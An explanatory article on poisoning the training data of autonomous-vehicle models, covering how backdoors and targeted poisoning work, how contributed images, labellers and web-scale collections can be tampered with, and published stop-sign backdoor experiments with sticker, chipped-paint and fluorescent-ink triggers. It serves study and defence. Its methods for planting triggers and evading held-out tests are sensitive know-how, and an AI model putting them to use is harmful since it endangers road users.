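# Malicious contributions to public datasets for autonomous vehicles: altered stop signs and falsified traffic data

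## How a driving system learns from data and how that data can be poisoned

Engineers write only part of an autonomous vehicle's software by hand. The rest comes from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until its answers match a large collection of recorded examples, such as photographs of road signs or the tracks of cars crossing a junction. Some of those examples come from outside the *developer*, the company that trains the driving system or sells the vehicle that uses it. A *contributor* is any outsider who supplies, uploads, edits or labels data. Most contributors mean no harm, but a malicious one can engage in *data poisoning*, changing training data so that a model trained on it behaves wrongly. Altered pictures of traffic signs can distort what a vehicle recognises, and falsified records of vehicle movement can distort what it expects other road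 users to do.

### From the camera image to the brakes

As a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles an hour, its cameras photograph the road many times a second. Many vehicles also have lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which does so with radio waves, but manufacturers differ widely. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists eight to eleven exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla, and 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation system. Lidar and radar help the system detect a flat plate at the roadside, but it relies mainly on cameras to read the word on the plate.

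The *perception model* is the learned part of the system that recognises objects such as signs, vehicles and pedestrians in this raw data. It can miss a sign from farther away. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed a real stop sign along the path a car would take and ran four object detectors on the footage. One of them, YOLOv3, found the unaltered sign in 80.1 per cent of frames at 20 to 25 metres and in every frame closer than that. The older YOLOv2 found it in only 31.3 per cent of frames at 15 to 20 metres, and in none from farther away.

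Because such gaps are normal, the system links detections over time in a tracking step rather than acting on single images. Wang and colleagues used a tracker based on the Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates where an object should appear in the next frame and corrects the estimate with the new detection. It can keep tracking an object through a few frames in which the detector missed it.

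Unlike stop signs, other road users move, so the system also needs a *prediction model*, a learned component that forecasts where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will go in the next few seconds. Before pulling away from a junction, for example, the car must judge whether a van on the crossing road will clear it in time.

A planner combines the tracked sign, the forecasts and the traffic rules into a path and a speed, and a controller converts these into commands for throttle, steering and brakes. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a car at 30 miles an hour needed about 15 metres to brake, so the system had to register the sign before that point. At this speed a car takes 0.37 seconds to go from 20 to 15 metres away, during which a camera running at 25 frames a second takes about nine pictures. The car can still stop if the system misses the sign in one of them, and several stickers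 that hid a sign from a detector in many frames still failed to make the simulated car run the stop sign. Correct readings in other pictures tend to make up for random errors, but they may not protect a poisoned model, because a wrong rule learned in training can produce the same error in all nine.

### Training and testing

A perception model usually learns from images that people have labelled, for example as "stop". For each image, the model computes a score for every possible class, and a *loss function* measures how far these scores are from the correct label as a single number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *parameters*, to lower the loss. After many passes over the data, the model has learned the patterns that best predict the labels. This procedure does not distinguish a pattern that matters, such as the octagonal outline of a stop sign, from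 one that happens to accompany a label.

Prediction models learn in a similar way, but often without human labelling. The input is a car's recorded path up to some moment, and the correct answer is the path it took next, so anyone who falsifies the recording also falsifies the answer.

Developers check a trained model on *held-out* data, meaning samples not used in training. The widely used German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) includes a test set for this purpose. *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describes how the team extracted the images from about ten hours of video of German roads. Because a passing car records the same sign many times, the team kept 30 evenly spaced images of each physical sign and put all 30 in either the training set or the test set. If near-identical pictures of one sign had appeared in both, a model could have scored well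 from memory. The dataset holds more than 51,800 images in 43 classes. The test set contains 12,630 images, and *DARTS* (2018), a study of deceptive traffic signs, gives the size of the training set as 39,209.

Convolutional neural networks, a type of model suited to images, outperformed the human test subjects in that first comparison. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), which presents computer-generated images of 211 classes of German signs, reports that there is little room left to improve on GTSRB, so a near-perfect score is unremarkable. The benchmark also uses signs that someone has already found and cropped, whereas a vehicle has to find them first.

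### The formal definition and the attacker's aims

Let D be the clean training set. Gupta and Passerone define poisoning as training on a different set,

D′ = D ∪ Δ, with |Δ| ≤ ε,

where Δ contains the samples that the attacker has injected, altered or mislabelled, and ε is a budget that caps their number. (The notation is slightly loose for altered samples, since the original version drops out of D.) The attacker wants D′ to yield a harmful model while staying statistically close enough to D to pass the developer's data checks.

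Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, express the search for effective poison as two nested problems. In simplified form:

choose Δ to maximise L(V, θ\*), where θ\* minimises ℒ(D ∪ Δ, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the developer minimises the training loss ℒ in good faith. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses Δ to give the resulting model a high loss L on a set of clean images V. Solving this exactly is rarely practical because each candidate Δ requires training a new model, so attackers use approximations. Many backdoor attacks skip the optimisation altogether.

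An attacker may aim to reduce a model's overall accuracy, which the literature calls an *availability* or *indiscriminate* attack. Cinà and colleagues illustrate this with a simple classifier that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs by a straight line. The poisoned samples rotate the line until ordinary stop signs fall on the wrong side. Such attacks typically require broad access to the data and are comparatively easy to notice. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that these attacks cause a large drop in standard performance figures.

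An attacker may instead want errors only on chosen inputs, such as pictures of one stop sign at one junction. This *targeted* poisoning leaves the rest of the model's behaviour largely intact and can succeed with a few carefully chosen samples.

The remaining aim is to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, is present. A trigger can be a sticker, a kind of light or another car's manoeuvre. In the basic version of the attack, the attacker adds samples that contain the trigger and carry a label of the attacker's choice. Training exploits any pattern that predicts labels, so the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. The finished model still classifies a plain stop sign correctly but classifies one with the trigger as, for example, a speed-limit sign.

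There are few recorded cases of poisoning outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal scanning service. Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016 after less than a day of hostile input from users. Senders of mass emails tried to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted manipulated ransomware samples to VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from public input after release, but none of them drives a vehicle.

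Researchers disagree about how hard data poisoning is to carry out. Vassilev and colleagues consider it difficult in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process, and Gupta and Passerone expect it to require privileged access to a data or model pipeline. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, stress instead that developers of deep-learning systems take so much data from open datasets, scraped web pages and outside vendors that inspecting every sample is impractical. Which view fits driving depends on how much outside data a vehicle developer uses and what checks that data goes through.

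### A sticker on a sign and a sticker in a training image

Poisoning differs from an *evasion attack*, which changes what a finished model sees without touching its training data. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe evasion as a search for an altered input x̃ that stays within a small distance r of the original x₀,

‖x̃ − x₀‖ ≤ r,

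and yet makes the model give a wrong answer. The parameters θ stay fixed throughout.

The same sticker can serve either purpose. On a real stop sign, it is an evasion attack that exploits a weakness the model already has, and the attacker usually has to compute a pattern that triggers this weakness. The attack affects only that sign, and the model classifies it as before once somebody peels the sticker off. If the attacker instead pastes the sticker into training images of stop signs and labels them "speed limit", training changes θ. Every vehicle that runs the model then has the fault, even before anyone has altered a real sign. The sticker can also be plain, because the model learns during training to associate it with "speed limit".

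According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, because the trigger must also appear in front of the deployed model. Targeted poisoning does not require control of test data. A trigger that occurs in ordinary traffic would loosen the requirement for backdoors, but it would also activate the backdoor at times the attacker did not choose.

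### False labels and correct labels

In *label flipping*, the attacker changes only the image's label. An annotator could do this without any technical skill. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may have to flip a large percentage of labels to degrade a whole model. A reviewer who compares the image with its label has a fair chance of catching the change. In Zhao and colleagues' classification, most backdoor attacks change both the image and the label, which leaves the same visible mismatch.

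*Clean-label poisoning* removes the mismatch because every altered sample keeps a label that looks correct to a human checker. The attacker changes only the image, often too slightly for a person to notice. One method is *feature collision*. Suppose the attacker wants the model to mistake a particular stop sign for a speed-limit sign. The attacker alters a correctly labelled picture of a real speed-limit sign so that its numerical representation inside the network is close to that of the stop sign. Training then teaches the model to classify images with similar representations, including the stop sign, as "speed limit".

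Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than those with false labels, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, but they rest on the more realistic assumption that the attacker does not control the labels. If a developer collects images from the public and has its own staff label them, contributors cannot flip labels but can still attempt a clean-label backdoor.

### Measuring an attack

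Most experiments report three numbers. Suppose a contributor alters 392 of the 39,209 GTSRB training images, adding a sticker to stop signs and relabelling them as speed limits. After training, a tester runs the model on the 12,630 ordinary test images and then on 200 of the test set's stop signs with the sticker added. The 392 and 200 are invented for illustration, but the sizes of the two sets are real.

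| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | Share of training samples that the attacker has altered or added | 392 of 39,209 = 1.0% |
| Clean accuracy | Share of ordinary, unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly | 12,500 of 12,630 = 99.0% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attacked test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted | 180 of 200 = 90% |

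Studies define the attack success rate differently. If the model assigns another ten of the 200 stickered signs to some third class, a study that counts every error will report 95 per cent instead of 90. Wang and colleagues counted the frames in which a detector failed to find the sign, so their figure does not include misclassifications. A low poisoning rate can also mislead. If the training set held 800 stop signs, an attacker who altered only stop signs, amounting to 1 per cent of the whole set, would have altered nearly half of them.

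### Why a held-out test can miss a backdoor

Let q be the share of test images that contain the trigger. The test score is then a weighted average,

score = (1 − q) × A(clean) + q × A(trigger),

where A(clean) is the model's accuracy on ordinary images and A(trigger) its accuracy on images with the trigger. If none of the 12,630 GTSRB test images carries the attacker's sticker, q is zero and the second term vanishes. The model in the example scores 99.0 per cent whether it classifies every stickered stop sign correctly or none of them. Even if five test images happened to contain something close enough to the sticker to activate the backdoor, the score would fall by only 0.04 percentage points, well within the differences a developer would expect between two training runs.

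An attacker can plant a backdoor without damaging the rest of the model, which makes it harder to notice. Zhao and colleagues explain that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned samples without a significant loss of performance on benign ones. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, had already built backdoored networks that performed very well on the user's own training and validation samples. Targeted poisoning also escapes notice because it leaves most test results unchanged. If it affects a single physical sign, at most 30 of the 12,630 test images can reveal it, and only if that sign is in the test set.

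A larger test set does not help if it contains only ordinary images. Drawing the test set from the same pool of contributed data as the training set can make matters worse. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, a random split would put about 126 images with the trigger and the false label into a test set of 12,630. A backdoored model would reproduce the false labels, and the scoring would count those answers as correct. A model without the backdoor would classify the same images as stop signs and lose about one percentage point, so a developer comparing test scores could choose the poisoned model.

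## How public contributions reach a vehicle developer's training data

An outsider can poison a model only if altered data passes the checks and enters a training set. Anyone who accepts the terms can download the best-known public driving datasets, but the companies that publish them collect the data with their own cars and do not accept recordings from outsiders. Outsiders have more influence over related material: photographs that volunteers upload to street-image platforms, dataset copies that other people publish, labels that contractors draw, and the general image collections used to train the pretrained models that a developer may adapt.

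### Street photographs uploaded by volunteers

Mapillary, owned by Facebook (now Meta) since 2020, collects geotagged street photographs from volunteers, and anyone who registers can contribute. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Mapillary* page, the two main methods are using a phone app and uploading dashcam or action-camera footage that includes GPS data from a computer. Uploading from a computer gives contributors time to edit the pictures first. Mapillary's software blurs faces and number plates and detects traffic signs, but neither step checks whether a photograph is genuine. Volunteers once confirmed the detected signs in an online game, which no longer works.

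*The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset of 100,000 photographs drawn from Mapillary's pool of contributed photographs, covering 313 classes of sign. An algorithm chose most of the candidates. It sampled country by country, favoured pictures in which Mapillary's software had already found a sign, and selected pictures taken far apart. Contributors could not add pictures to the dataset directly, and the distance rule limited how many one person could get in by photographing a single street.

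Fifteen trained annotators then approved or rejected each candidate, drew a box around every sign and assigned it a class, so at least two people saw each sign. In a follow-up check of 5,000 images with 26,000 signs, a second annotator found that 0.5 per cent of the boxes needed correction, that the first had missed 0.89 per cent of the signs, and that 2.45 per cent of the boxes marked something other than a sign. These figures do not cover errors in the assigned class. *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024) describes another check on part of the dataset, which also added signs the original team had missed.

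With this procedure, a contributor has little chance of introducing a false label, though a clean-label attack remains possible.

Nearly half of the dataset received less scrutiny. For 47,547 images, software worked out where the camera had stood, matched the signs to those in a neighbouring annotated picture and copied the labels. This produced 87,358 labels that no annotator drew or chose. The team selected these images because they were close to annotated ones, so the distance rule did not protect this part of the set. To keep the evaluation fair, the team took them only from near training images, which also means that any trigger hidden among them would be unlikely to appear in the test set.

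The dataset is free for academic research. Contributors grant Mapillary a perpetual right to use their photographs commercially, so companies can obtain the photographs by agreement with Mapillary.

KartaView, formerly OpenStreetCam, is a platform similar to Mapillary. *Crowdsourcing Street View Imagery* compares the two in four American metropolitan areas, using data up to August 2018. Mapillary averaged between 0.21 and 0.75 contributors per grid cell, because most cells had no pictures. Cells with coverage averaged two or three contributors. KartaView had about seven in Detroit and two in Washington. Coverage has probably grown since, but where only two people have photographed a street, there is little independent material to compare with a suspicious upload.

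### Copies on sharing sites

Kaggle, Roboflow and Hugging Face host datasets that account holders upload, including copies and excerpts of well-known benchmarks. Whoever uploads a copy can change anything in it, including the images, the labels, and the split between training and test data. Users can compare the copy with the original, which is easiest if the original publisher lists a *cryptographic hash* of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

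On Hugging Face, for example, the user mickeykang offers *Ev-Waymo*, a subsample of the Waymo Open Dataset, which the robotaxi company Waymo publishes for research. The accompanying notice limits the subsample to non-commercial research and refers users to Waymo's licence, which lets people share copies and modified versions only with others who have registered and accepted its terms (Waymo, 2025). The chip maker NVIDIA forbids users of its driving dataset from hosting it anywhere else. These rules control who may hold a copy but do not show whether it matches the original.

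Such copies probably appeal most to students and researchers who want a small download in a convenient format. A company that buys a commercial licence has little reason to use them, but it could still be affected if it adopted a published model trained on an altered copy.

### Paid outside labellers

Outsiders who label data directly control what a model learns to treat as correct. The robotaxi company Motional published nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, and credits the labelling company Scale AI with the annotations. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* that Scale AI is also credited for PandaSet, and that BDD100K, a large collection of American driving videos, used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

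*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Scale AI checked the nuScenes labels in several rounds but did not document how. Motional's own team then reviewed every object again, checking its size and class once and its position, orientation and attributes in each labelled frame. The team also watched videos of every scene with the labels drawn in, which revealed several missing objects, and used semi-automated checks to find objects with unusual sizes or incomplete attributes. Few buyers of labelling services are likely to do this much checking. The team was also looking for honest mistakes, and a malicious labeller could try to make changes that resemble them.

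Chen and colleagues base their attack on a malicious labeller of this kind, but they assume unusually broad access. Their attacker sees the whole training set, inserts new vehicle movements, and changes both the driving system's recorded actions and the rewards from which it learns. Someone paid to draw boxes around cars can do much less, such as leave out a box, shift it or choose the wrong class.

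Some publishers now use software instead of human labellers for part of the work. In NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, a subset of its driving data from March 2026, software estimated the bounding boxes from the sensor recordings. This removes the outside labeller, but any fault in the software affects every clip it processes.

### Images fetched from web addresses

The largest image collections are too big or too legally awkward to distribute as files, so their publishers release a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an outsider could exploit the delay between the list's release and the download.

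In *split-view poisoning*, the publisher and the user see different pictures at the same address. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and decide what appears at every address under it. The published list and its captions stay the same, so the user has no obvious sign that the picture has changed.

This costs very little. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned pictures, for $60 a year. LAION-400M lists 408 million images, so 0.01 per cent is about 41,000 of them. For $1,000, the attacker could control at least 0.05 per cent of LAION-400M and 0.10 per cent of COYO-700M. To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the team bought expired domains from ten collections and counted the requests. It recorded more than 800 downloads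 that an attacker could have poisoned. (The team served no pictures at all, so nobody received altered data.)

Replacing a much smaller share of the pictures, 0.00025 per cent, was enough to change a model. The team chose captions whose pictures it could have taken over for $1,000, replaced 1,000 of those pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. In 60 per cent of attempts, the model assigned one chosen picture to the class the team wanted. The poisoning targeted single pictures, so the 60 per cent figure does not apply to a backdoor that works on any stop sign.

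Publishers can prevent split-view poisoning by listing a hash of each original picture, and six of the affected collections now do so. But harmless changes to a picture also change its hash. Of the 3.3 million pictures in an older collection, Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals, so a user who insists on matching hashes would lose most of the collection.

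The other attack, *frontrunning*, targets websites that anyone can edit and that publish copies of their content on a schedule. Wikipedia makes a full copy of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker who makes a harmful edit shortly before then may get it into the published copy, where it remains even if editors soon undo it on the live page.

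The team estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles in this way. Of the 35 other language editions it studied, 22 were easier to poison, and the shares ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent. The team calculated these figures from past edits because it considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia for a test. In practice, edit limits and account bans would keep an attacker well below them.

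None of the collections in the study contains driving data. They matter to vehicle developers because general image and language models are trained on them, and some driving systems now use those models as a starting point.

### Open driving logs and pretrained models

In March 2025, Hugging Face and the company Yaak announced Learning to Drive (L2D), a dataset that Yaak had recorded over three years with 60 driving-school cars in 30 German cities. In *LeRobot goes to driving school*, Yaak invites the public to search its whole archive of more than a petabyte and propose episodes for future releases, subject to community review. Outsiders can therefore influence which of Yaak's recordings enter the dataset but cannot upload their own. A malicious contributor could at most try to skew the selection, for instance towards scenes in which learners drive badly.

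L2D also relies on OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit. Yaak generates the driving instructions and waypoints automatically by matching each car's GPS track to this map, so vandalism of the map could attach a false instruction to a genuine recording. By autumn 2024, Mapillary had counted more than 350,000 changes to the map that used its photographs as a reference.

Motional released nuReasoning in September 2026. It contains 20,000 unusual traffic scenes from Motional's own fleet, with written explanations of why the car acted as it did. According to Motional (2026), people verified the 247,000 annotations, and users had already downloaded an earlier sample more than 50,000 times. NVIDIA's full driving dataset holds 1,700 hours of recordings from 25 countries. Both releases lead more developers to depend on a shared source, but neither company accepts recordings from the public.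 An attacker would need access to the company, one of its suppliers or its storage to poison such data at its origin.

Pretrained models bring outside data into a vehicle less visibly. A developer can *fine-tune* a model that somebody else trained, which means continuing its training on a smaller, more specific dataset. NVIDIA promotes its open driving model Alpamayo for this purpose, and Yaak expects users of L2D to build on models already trained on pictures and text from the internet. The developer can inspect the fine-tuning data but often not the original model's training data, where a poisoned web image would be.

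A company that records its own data may still use tools trained on someone else's. Fong and colleagues explain that Motional used public datasets to train the detector that blurs faces and number plates in its nuScenes dataset. A fault in that detector would mainly affect privacy, but the example shows how public data can influence a dataset that a company recorded itself.

### What production vehicles learn from

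Licences determine which public datasets a company may lawfully use in a product, and the terms vary widely.

| Dataset | Commercial use | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open | Only under a separate agreement | Users may not operate a vehicle, or assist its operation, with the data or with models trained on it |
| nuScenes | Yes, under a commercial licence | Free for academic use |
| BDD100K | Only for members of the university's partner programmes | Free for education, research and not-for-profit use |
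| NVIDIA's driving dataset | Yes | Only for a company's internal development of driving systems with NVIDIA technology; the licence expires after 12 months |

Argoverse, another large public collection, is open only to non-commercial users under its *Terms and Conditions*. Waymo's standard terms forbid a company from putting a model into a car even if it used the Waymo Open Dataset only for fine-tuning. Under the terms for nuScenes and NVIDIA's dataset, public data can reach a commercial vehicle. Licences are only legal barriers, however, and a developer may not know what data was used to train a model it downloads.

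Academic papers on poisoning often assume that the industry relies on public data. In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues write that many self-driving companies use public datasets or collect lidar data from car owners, but their introduction does not name one. They also assume that the owners usually label the data themselves. This seems unlikely for three-dimensional boxes, because labeling them for nuScenes required expert annotators and special software.

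Waymo describes its open dataset as "only a fraction of the data on which the Waymo Driver is trained". Both the public and private data come from the company's own operations, so a poisoned Mapillary photograph is unlikely to reach Waymo's training data. Someone could still alter a real sign where the fleet will record it, but one sign would contribute very few images to such a large collection.

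Smaller developers have fewer alternatives to public data. NVIDIA calls it impractical and costly for academic researchers and small enterprises to run a fleet for months, particularly as developers typically use only about 10 per cent of the footage for training. A start-up or parts supplier that fine-tunes a public model on public data is therefore more exposed to malicious contributions than a robotaxi company with its own fleet. This difference may not apply to the risk from outside labellers, because a company can record all its data itself and still pay others to label it. Chen and colleagues describe outsourced labelling as routine in the industry.

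### Accidental errors and known attacks

Accidental labelling errors give some idea of how much the usual checks miss. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-labelled KITTI, a driving dataset from 2012 that is still widely used. Several people in turn marked every object they could find, and at least 11 people then chose a class for each object. The number of labelled objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348.

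The number of additions that count as errors depends on the definition. Under a loose count, missing objects amounted to 57.4 per cent of the original labels, but this includes objects in distant or crowded areas that the KITTI team had deliberately marked as "don't care". A stricter count includes only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and that the new annotators largely agreed on.

| Strict count, as a share of original labels | KITTI | Cityscapes |
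|---|---|---|
| Missing objects | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Badly placed boxes | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The strict figures are the fairer measure of how well the original checks worked. Even by that measure, KITTI already contained more accidental error than a labeller would add by deliberately leaving out about 1 per cent of objects, a rate often used in poisoning experiments. Wrong class labels are rarer, especially in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, so a batch of false ones should be easier to notice. The comparison may not hold for traffic signs, because the re-labelled classes in both datasets are road users.

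Software does not find these errors reliably either. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18 per cent of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that automated detection missed up to 66 per cent of the errors. *AutoVDC* (2025) identifies 39 wrong labels in KITTI test data, including vans labelled as cars and boxes around objects completely hidden from the camera. Penquitt and colleagues found that detection methods that worked well on artificially inserted errors did poorly on real ones.

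Accidental errors are also less harmful than deliberate ones. Carlini and colleagues point out that large models tolerate a lot of random noise in their training data, but that deliberately altering a tiny amount of the data can produce a mistake the attacker has chosen. KITTI's errors are scattered, so they do not all train a model to give the same wrong answer, as a set of poisoned samples would.

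The published evidence for driving datasets consists of such accidents and of laboratory attacks. Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both base the case for their scenarios on how companies obtain data and labels rather than on a real incident.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real cases of split-view poisoning in two web collections by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, although about three-quarters of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. They examined only a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changes, so they could have missed a small attack elsewhere in the collection.

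## Stop-sign images with a hidden trigger

The simplest backdoors in sign classifiers need only a small mark and a false label on some of the stop-sign images. During ordinary training, the classifier learns to associate the mark with the false label.

### How the backdoor forms

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 392 of 800 stop-sign images carry a sticker and the label "speed limit", while the other 408 are plain and correctly labelled. A common loss for a single image is

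loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the label in the dataset. A model that ignored the sticker could not tell the two groups apart. At best, it could give every stop sign a 49 per cent probability of being a speed limit, which matches the share of false labels and results in an average loss of about 0.69. A model that uses the sticker can assign 99 per cent to the recorded label in both groups, which brings the average loss down to 0.01. Training therefore favours the model that uses the sticker.

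The model could also memorise the 392 images one by one, but the sticker is easier to learn because it looks much the same in all of them, while the signs differ in angle, light and distance. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), a study of removing backdoors, notes that models generally learn poisoned samples more easily than clean ones.

Without the 408 plain images, the model might learn that every red octagon is a speed limit sign, and the developer would notice at the first test. But these images only teach the model to read unmarked signs correctly, so it may also respond to marks other than the attacker's trigger. *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, a 2025 conference paper by Jiang, Li and colleagues, used a particular pattern of chipped paint as the trigger. In the first version, random chips also activated the backdoor in 87.7 per cent of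 cases on the German benchmark GTSRB. Adding decoys, which are images of signs with random chips and correct labels, reduced the figure to 0.05 per cent.

### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2017. The attacker they considered was a company that trains a model for a customer, which has more power than a contributor because it can change the training procedure as well as the data. Their sign experiments, however, used poisoned images with false labels.

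The dataset contained 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three groups, which were stop signs, speed limits and warning signs. The model was Faster R-CNN, a detector in which one network extracts visual features from the whole picture, a second proposes regions that might contain a sign, and a third classifies each region. The team copied training images and pasted a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto the sign. Software scaled the mark to the sign but did not tilt it to match the sign's angle.

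In the main experiment, the team counted an attack as successful if the model classified a marked stop sign as a speed limit.

| Model | Attack success | Clean accuracy, average of the three groups | Clean accuracy, speed limits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

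Gu and colleagues report that the backdoor reduced accuracy on clean images by less than 1 per cent. This is true for the square and flower triggers, but the bomb trigger reduced accuracy by almost three percentage points. All three backdoored models also became worse at classifying ordinary speed-limit signs, by between 4 and 12 points. A developer who checked accuracy for each group of signs would therefore have been more likely to notice the attack than one who checked only the average.

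In a variant of the attack that used random false labels, the backdoored model classified only 1.3 per cent of marked signs correctly. An unpoisoned model classified 82.0 per cent of the same images correctly, down from 90.0 per cent without the mark. The mark therefore causes some of the errors by itself, and the poisoning causes the rest.

For a physical test, the team stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near its office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This shows that a backdoor learned from marks pasted into images can respond to a real one, but a single photograph doesn't show how often it would work at different distances and angles or in different weather.

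The paper does not give a poisoning rate for the sign experiments. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the attack worked with 10 per cent of the training data poisoned, the lowest share the team tried.

### Retraining for Swedish signs

The team also examined what happens when someone downloads the backdoored model and adapts it to another country's signs. In the American model, it had found three groups of neurons in the last feature-extracting layer that activated only when the mark was present. People often fine-tune a model by keeping the feature-extracting layers and retraining only the final layers, which assign classes. The team did this with clean images of Swedish signs, so the neurons that responded to the mark stayed in place.

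The resulting Swedish model classified 74.9 per cent of plain signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7 per cent of a model derived from an unpoisoned one. Its accuracy on marked signs was 61.6 per cent, compared with 70.2 per cent for the unpoisoned version, so the backdoor had survived in a much weaker form.

The paper's summary reports a larger drop in accuracy, 25 per cent. The team produced it by multiplying the input weights of the suspicious neurons by 20 before passing the model on. Accuracy then fell to 45.1 per cent on marked signs and 68.3 per cent on plain ones. Someone who publishes a pretrained model could do this, but a contributor of training images could not.

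### Other sign collections

The BadNets results came from one small American dataset. *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (Rehman, Ekelhart and Mayer, 2019) extended the work by systematically evaluating backdoor attacks on several traffic-sign benchmarks.

The patch's success rate varies with the dataset. In *FRBAT*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested a BadNets-style patch as a baseline for their own attack. With 5 per cent of the images poisoned, the patch's average success rate across four types of network was 90.7 per cent on GTSRB, 87.8 per cent on a Chinese collection and 71.3 per cent on the Belgian collection BelgiumTS, where one network reached only 53.5 per cent.

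### Triggers that look natural or stay invisible

A yellow note or a picture of a bomb on a stop sign is conspicuous, and anyone who sees it can remove it, so later researchers looked for triggers that people would ignore or could not see. Jiang and colleagues chose chipped paint, and Wu and colleagues chose fluorescent ink that shows up only under an ultraviolet lamp. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used graffiti on buildings, combined with a question in another language.

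| Trigger | Training data | Poisoning rate | Attack success, digital | Clean accuracy (unpoisoned model) | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipped paint (Jiang and colleagues) | GTSRB | 5%, plus 5% decoys | 99.2–99.7% | 93.2–93.5% (93.8–94.1%) | 1,000 photos of ten real signs |
| Fluorescent ink (Wu and colleagues) | GTSRB | 5% | 97.1% | 96.4% (96.4%) | Sign on a closed test road |
| Graffiti and translated question (Wang, Liang and colleagues) | DriveLM-nuScenes | 2.5–10% | 75–100% | Mixed results on text scores | None |

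For chipped paint and ink, attack success is the share of marked signs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. For graffiti, it is the share of triggered test cases in which the model produces the attacker's chosen output.

The attacker in the chipped-paint study resembles a malicious contributor who provides data but neither controls the training nor knows which model the developer will use. Software found the outline of the sign in each picture and added white patches along its edge, where paint often peels. Counting the decoys, which the attacker also has to supply, the share of altered images is 10 per cent, although half of them have correct labels.

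Jiang and colleagues then reproduced the chips on ten real signs and took 1,000 photographs. The models trained on GTSRB assigned 91.7 to 93.5 per cent of these to the attacker's class, somewhat fewer than in the digital test. With the Chinese collection, the attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time in the digital test and about 92 per cent in photographs. The team ran a classifier on the photographs and did not test a moving car or a system that combines several frames.

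The same team tried a coloured filter in front of the car's camera as a trigger, which leaves the sign untouched. The attack succeeded in 90.5 to 96.2 per cent of physical tests. An attacker would need access to the car to attach the filter, and could then interfere with the camera in simpler ways.

Wu and colleagues used an ink that is transparent in ordinary light, so an inspector would find nothing wrong with the sign in daylight. The ink glows green under the lamp. In a one-minute video, the model classified the sign correctly before and after the team applied the ink, misclassified it when the lamp was on, and classified it correctly again when the lamp went off.

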